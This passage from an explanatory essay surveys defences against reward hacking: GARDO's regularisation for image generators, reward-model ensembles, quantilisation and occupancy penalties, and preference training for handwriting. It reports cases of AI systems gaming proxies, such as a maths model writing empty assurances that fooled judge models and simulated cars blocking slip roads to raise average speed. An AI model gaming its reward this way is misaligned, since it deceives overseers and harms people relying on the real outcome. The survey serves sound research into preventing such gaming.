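GARDO also updates the model that the penalty compares the generator with. A fixed starting model becomes a less useful reference as the generator improves, so GARDO replaces it with a copy of the current generator every 100 training steps, or sooner if the two drift too far apart.

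To preserve variety, GARDO uses a vision network, DINOv3, to measure the distance between each image and the most similar other image made for the same request. If an image scores above the average for that request, GARDO multiplies its advantage by this distance, so good images are reinforced more when they are also unusual. Images below average get no such adjustment, because otherwise the generator could benefit from making images that are merely unusual.

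He and colleagues also found that it helps not to divide the advantage by the group's standard deviation. In the earlier handwriting example, that division turned a single misread letter into an advantage of −3.9. Without the division, the advantage is −0.04, compared with −0.18 for the note that was missing a word.

The next table gives results for text rendering. The middle three rows show results after 600 training steps. The two ordinary versions in the table also omit the division. PickScore and HPSv3 estimate people's preferences, and CLIPScore measures how well the image matches the request.

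| Version | Text accuracy | PickScore | CLIPScore | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.58 | 22.40 | 28.2 | 9.70 |
| No penalty | 0.92 | 22.05 | 28.0 | 8.32 |
| Penalty on every image | 0.86 | 22.45 | 28.6 | 9.89 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 22.41 | 28.7 | 9.75 |
| GARDO after 1,400 steps | 0.96 | 22.31 | 28.7 | 9.51 |

With GARDO, the model learned to write as accurately as the version with no penalty, without the same loss on the other scores. The ordinary penalty protected those scores about as well but slowed the learning. On a second task, which tested whether images had the right objects, colours and positions, GARDO reached 0.95 against 0.81 for the ordinary penalty, but its HPSv3 score fell to 9.27 while the ordinary penalty's rose to 10.17.

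He and colleagues also list Aesthetic, ImageReward and diversity as unseen measures, but these three are weaker evidence. Aesthetic and ImageReward are used to choose which images get the penalty, and the diversity measure uses the same DINOv3 features as the diversity bonus. On the second task, adding the bonus raised diversity from 19.98 to 24.95, above the original generator's 21.84. The bonus therefore works as designed, but it might not make letters vary as a person's do, because DINOv3 might respond more to a new background than to a differently shaped "g".

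In the last row of the table, GARDO appears to slow the damage but not stop it. Between 600 and 1,400 steps, text accuracy rose, but PickScore and HPSv3 both fell below their starting values. One likely reason is that GARDO replaces the comparison model. After each replacement, the penalty no longer counts earlier drift, so it limits the pace of change but not the total. The check is also limited. Hong and colleagues tested Aesthetic and ImageReward, among other scores, on flawed images, and Aesthetic rated the flawed image higher more than half the time.

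### Several judges

If one reward model has quirks, engineers can train several and average their scores, or use the lowest score so that all of them have to approve. How much an average helps depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, start from a standard formula for the variance of the average error of *J* judges:

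$$V=\frac{\sigma^2}{J}\,\bigl[1+(J-1)\rho\bigr]$$

Here σ² is the variance of one judge's error and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Four judges are equivalent to four independent judges if ρ is 0, but to only 1.6 if ρ is 0.5. With ρ at 0.5, even a hundred judges are equivalent to slightly less than two independent ones.

Disagreement between the judges reveals only the errors they don't share. Suppose all of Robotica's judges overrate heavily inked notes by 10 points. Their scores would look the same if those notes really were 10 points better. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can distinguish these two cases, so Robotica needs some outside measure of quality.

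Outside measures have errors too. If Robotica subtracts a reader's grade from every judge's score and the reader was too harsh, all the judges will seem to share a fault, that of overrating the note. Afrin and Shihab propose getting two grades with independent errors, calculating each judge's errors once from each grade, and measuring how much the two sets of errors vary together. The readers' mistakes then average out. This fails if the readers share a bias, so Afrin and Shihab suggest using very different kinds of measures, such as an exact checker and a separate judge.

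In experiments, using several judges helps but doesn't solve the problem. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that groups of reward models reduced over-optimisation. Groups worked better when their models differed from pretraining onward than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Some kinds of reward hacking remained because every model in the group made similar errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as the number of judges *n* grows, the result approaches the best one at a rate of 1/√*n* if the judges are right on average. If they share a bias, it approaches the result of training on that bias.

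In its mathematics experiment, *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* averaged the verdicts of four different judge models. This made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the model being trained had learned to write empty assurances that most of the judges accepted.

Showing the evaluator the true answer to 10% of the problems kept accuracy stable, and even 1% largely prevented the collapse. It is surprising that so few answers were enough, and the logarithm in the reward may be part of the reason. Suppose an honest solution usually gets a 95% chance of a "Yes" and an empty but confident one gets 99%. The trick then gains only about 0.04 in reward. When the evaluator can see the true answer, a wrong solution might get a 0.5% chance, which costs about 5.3. Over 99 ordinary problems and one checked problem, the trick gains about 4.1 and loses 5.3. (These chances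 are invented, and many training methods rescale the rewards for each problem, which would change the sum.)

Robotica could do something similar by having people read one card in a hundred, as long as the arm could not predict which cards they would read. Their readings would be a firm check on spelling, which has a right answer, and a weaker check on style, where readers disagree.

### Pass marks and quantilisation

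Turry's GOOD rating is a pass mark, so the arm gains nothing by making a GOOD note resemble the samples even more closely. But Turry's goal counts the passes:

$$\text{total}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[s_i\ge m]$$

Each note *i* adds 1 to the total if its similarity *s<sub>i</sub>* reaches the pass mark *m*, and 0 otherwise. Nothing limits the number of notes, *N*, so a billion passable notes score a thousand times as much as a million superb ones. A system that maximises this total gains nothing by improving a note beyond the pass mark, but it still gains by writing more notes. Robotica would have to cap the total as well, and even then the system might keep recounting its notes to make sure it had reached the cap.

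*Quantilisation*, which Jessica Taylor proposed while at MIRI, avoids maximising altogether. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantiliser starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person would be likely to take. It ranks them by score and picks at random from the top part, for example the top 10%. If *D*(*a*) is the ordinary probability of an action and *q* is the fraction it picks from, its own probability of taking that action satisfies

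$$Q(a)\le\frac{D(a)}{q}$$

A quantiliser that uses the top 10% is therefore at most ten times as likely to take any given action as the people it imitates. Taylor shows that its expected harm is also at most ten times theirs, regardless of what the score fails to measure.

The smears, which were one note in 1,000 and had a quality of −3, are a good test of a quantiliser. When it picks at random from the top 10% of notes by score, smears make up 1% of the output and the average quality is 1.20. With the top 1%, smears make up 10% and the average is 1.42. With the top 0.1%, the output is all smears. A quantiliser therefore still needs a sensible *q*, but a moderate value does far better than taking the best of 1,000 notes, which gave −1.05.

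MIRI warns that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games, and Turry's job is repetitive. Suppose a human clerk orders extra paper on one day in ten, at random, and having more paper raises the score. A quantiliser that picks each day from the top 10% of the clerk's actions will order extra paper every day. Each day's choice stays within the tenfold limit, but the clerk would order on all 30 days of a month only once in 10³⁰ months. If the quantiliser instead picked a whole month's plan from the top 10% of the clerk's months, it would order about six times, instead of the clerk's usual three. Robotica would then need to know what normal months look like, which is harder than knowing what normal days look like.

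Tests of quantilisers are few and small. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) used a grid in which good tiles gave a reward of 0.9 and one faulty tile appeared to give 1 but actually gave 0. An ordinary learning agent spent nearly all its time on the faulty tile. A quantilising agent had about the same observed reward and a far higher true reward, though its results varied more.

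Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilisers on harder tasks, using recorded human play. In one task, a simulated hopping robot was supposed to move forward, but its score rewarded leaning forward, and an agent trained on the score leaned until it fell over. Quantilisers beat the agent trained on the score in all three tasks. They beat imitation of the human players only in the hopping task, and by a clear margin only when they used the top 1% of the recordings. In the other two tasks they did somewhat worse than imitation, although Carey writes in the abstract that quantilisation outperforms the baselines.

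Taylor's guarantee, as Carey restates it, also assumes that the score is never too low. If the score is too high by *k* on average for ordinary behaviour, a quantiliser's true performance is at least its average score minus *k*/*q*. With *k* at 0.5 and *q* at 0.1, notes that score 8 on average are guaranteed an average true value of at least 3. Only one of Carey's tasks, a pinball game, met this assumption, and there the quantilisers did worse than imitation. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because it only sets a minimum and it assumes a perfect quantiliser, while Carey's were neural networks trained on a few hundred games.

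### Penalising where a system ends up

A KL penalty usually compares a system's actions with those of its starting model one step at a time, but small differences can add up over many steps. If an arm starts each letter half a millimetre lower than the one before, no single movement looks unusual, but by the end of "Thank you for your order" the writing is about a centimetre too low.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan propose comparing how often the system and the starting model reach each state and take each action there. These frequencies, rescaled to add up to 1, are called the *occupancy measure*, and they correspond to η in the earlier geometric account. This comparison would catch the arm with the sinking letters, because the starting model's pen hardly ever gets that low.

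They define a reasonable proxy as one that has a positive correlation *r* with the true reward under some base policy, such as the starting model. Reward hacking then means that optimising the proxy makes the true reward lower than the base policy's. Under these definitions, they prove that

$$\frac{\Delta G}{\sigma_G}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta M}{\sigma_M}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

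Δ*G* and Δ*M* are the gains in target and proxy over the base policy, and each σ is a standard deviation under that policy. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far the occupancy has moved from the base policy's, and it grows very quickly if the system often reaches states that the base policy almost never reached.

Suppose *r* is 0.8 and training raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the target must have risen by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8, or half a standard deviation. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the target may have fallen. Engineers can train on the proxy minus a penalty for χ² and check whether the bound stays above zero. They need to estimate *r* by measuring the target on at least a sample of the base policy's behaviour.

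The researchers tested this on simulations of traffic, a pandemic and insulin treatment. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed, and self-driving cars learned to block the slip roads so that motorway traffic could move faster. The table shows the true reward. Numbers closer to zero are better, and they can only be meaningfully compared within a row.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | Trained on the true reward |
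|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

The difference between the two penalties was greatest for insulin, where giving slightly too little each time led to dangerous glucose levels. Penalising actions gave no improvement over the base policy, while penalising occupancy achieved most of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. A KL penalty on occupancy did almost as well, at −48.9, so most of that improvement came from the switch to occupancy. In the pandemic simulation, even the better penalty achieved less than half of the possible improvement.

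These results use the best penalty strength, which the researchers chose by looking at the true reward. They also report that occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of strengths, which matters more in practice because developers who need a proxy usually can't check the true reward. Measuring occupancy requires training another network to distinguish the system's behaviour from the base policy's, and that network can be wrong.

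For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two kinds of penalty are the same. Chi-squared did only slightly better than KL (16.94 against 16.81, from a starting value of 16.37). The same would be true of a program that produces an image of a note in one go. An arm that writes stroke by stroke takes many steps, so it could benefit from the difference between the penalties.

### When people's preferences are the proxy

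People's preferences can also be a proxy, so Robotica may not avoid these problems by training on what people like. *Japanese Handwriting Generation Based on Human Preference Feedback Using Direct Preference Optimization*, by Kuwata, Mibayashi and colleagues, shows how this can happen in a model trained on preferences.

They trained their generator first on fonts and then on just 30 handwritten characters in each of four styles. For each style, the generator produced 1,333 pairs of images. The first author discarded pairs that were too close to call and marked the better image in each of the rest, which left 30 to 177 choices per style. They then trained the generator to make the preferred images more likely, without a separate reward model.

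Two students rated the results for readability and style separately, from 1 to 5, without knowing which generator had drawn them. The ratings covered 39 characters that the generator had not been trained on in handwritten form.

| Style | Readability | Style fidelity | LPIPS (lower is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calligrapher | 3.96 → 4.08 | 4.31 → 3.87 | 0.262 → 0.265 | 125.6 → 129.6 |
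| Brush | 4.44 → 4.55 | 4.12 → 3.83 | 0.221 → 0.228 | 97.2 → 99.4 |
| Marker | 4.49 → 4.73 | 4.03 → 4.12 | 0.220 → 0.216 | 93.2 → 91.3 |
| Pen | 4.65 → 4.77 | 4.65 → 4.68 | 0.198 → 0.200 | 74.4 → 71.4 |

Readability rose in every style, but fidelity fell in the two most complex ones. The first author's criteria for choosing between images could explain this result. A clean background came first, then a legible and correctly built character, and only then features of the style, such as fading ink, so a clearer image was chosen over one that looked more like brushwork. Each choice recorded only which image was better, not what was lost, so training could give up style for legibility whenever the two conflicted.

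Kuwata and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria can conflict, but mainly blame the complexity of the styles and the shortage of examples. The shortage may explain the results for the calligrapher's style, which had only 30 usable choices, but not those for the brush, which had 134, more than the marker's 122. Researchers would have to collect choices based on style alone and train on those to tell these explanations apart.

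In the pen style, LPIPS got slightly worse while FID and both human ratings improved, possibly because LPIPS compares each image with only one real character. The improvement in the style rating is too small to rely on, though. If each student rated one image per character, a rise of 0.03 amounts to two or three points across 78 ratings, compared with about 23 points for the brush's fall of 0.29.

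The students' separate ratings showed a loss of style that the combined preference had hidden. Kuwata and colleagues suggest also training on a separate set of choices for each aim. Robotica would then have to decide how much brushwork to give up for a clearer letter. Any simple rule for that trade-off is another proxy, and a theorem by Skalse and colleagues implies that it will almost certainly rank some pair of policies in the wrong order.
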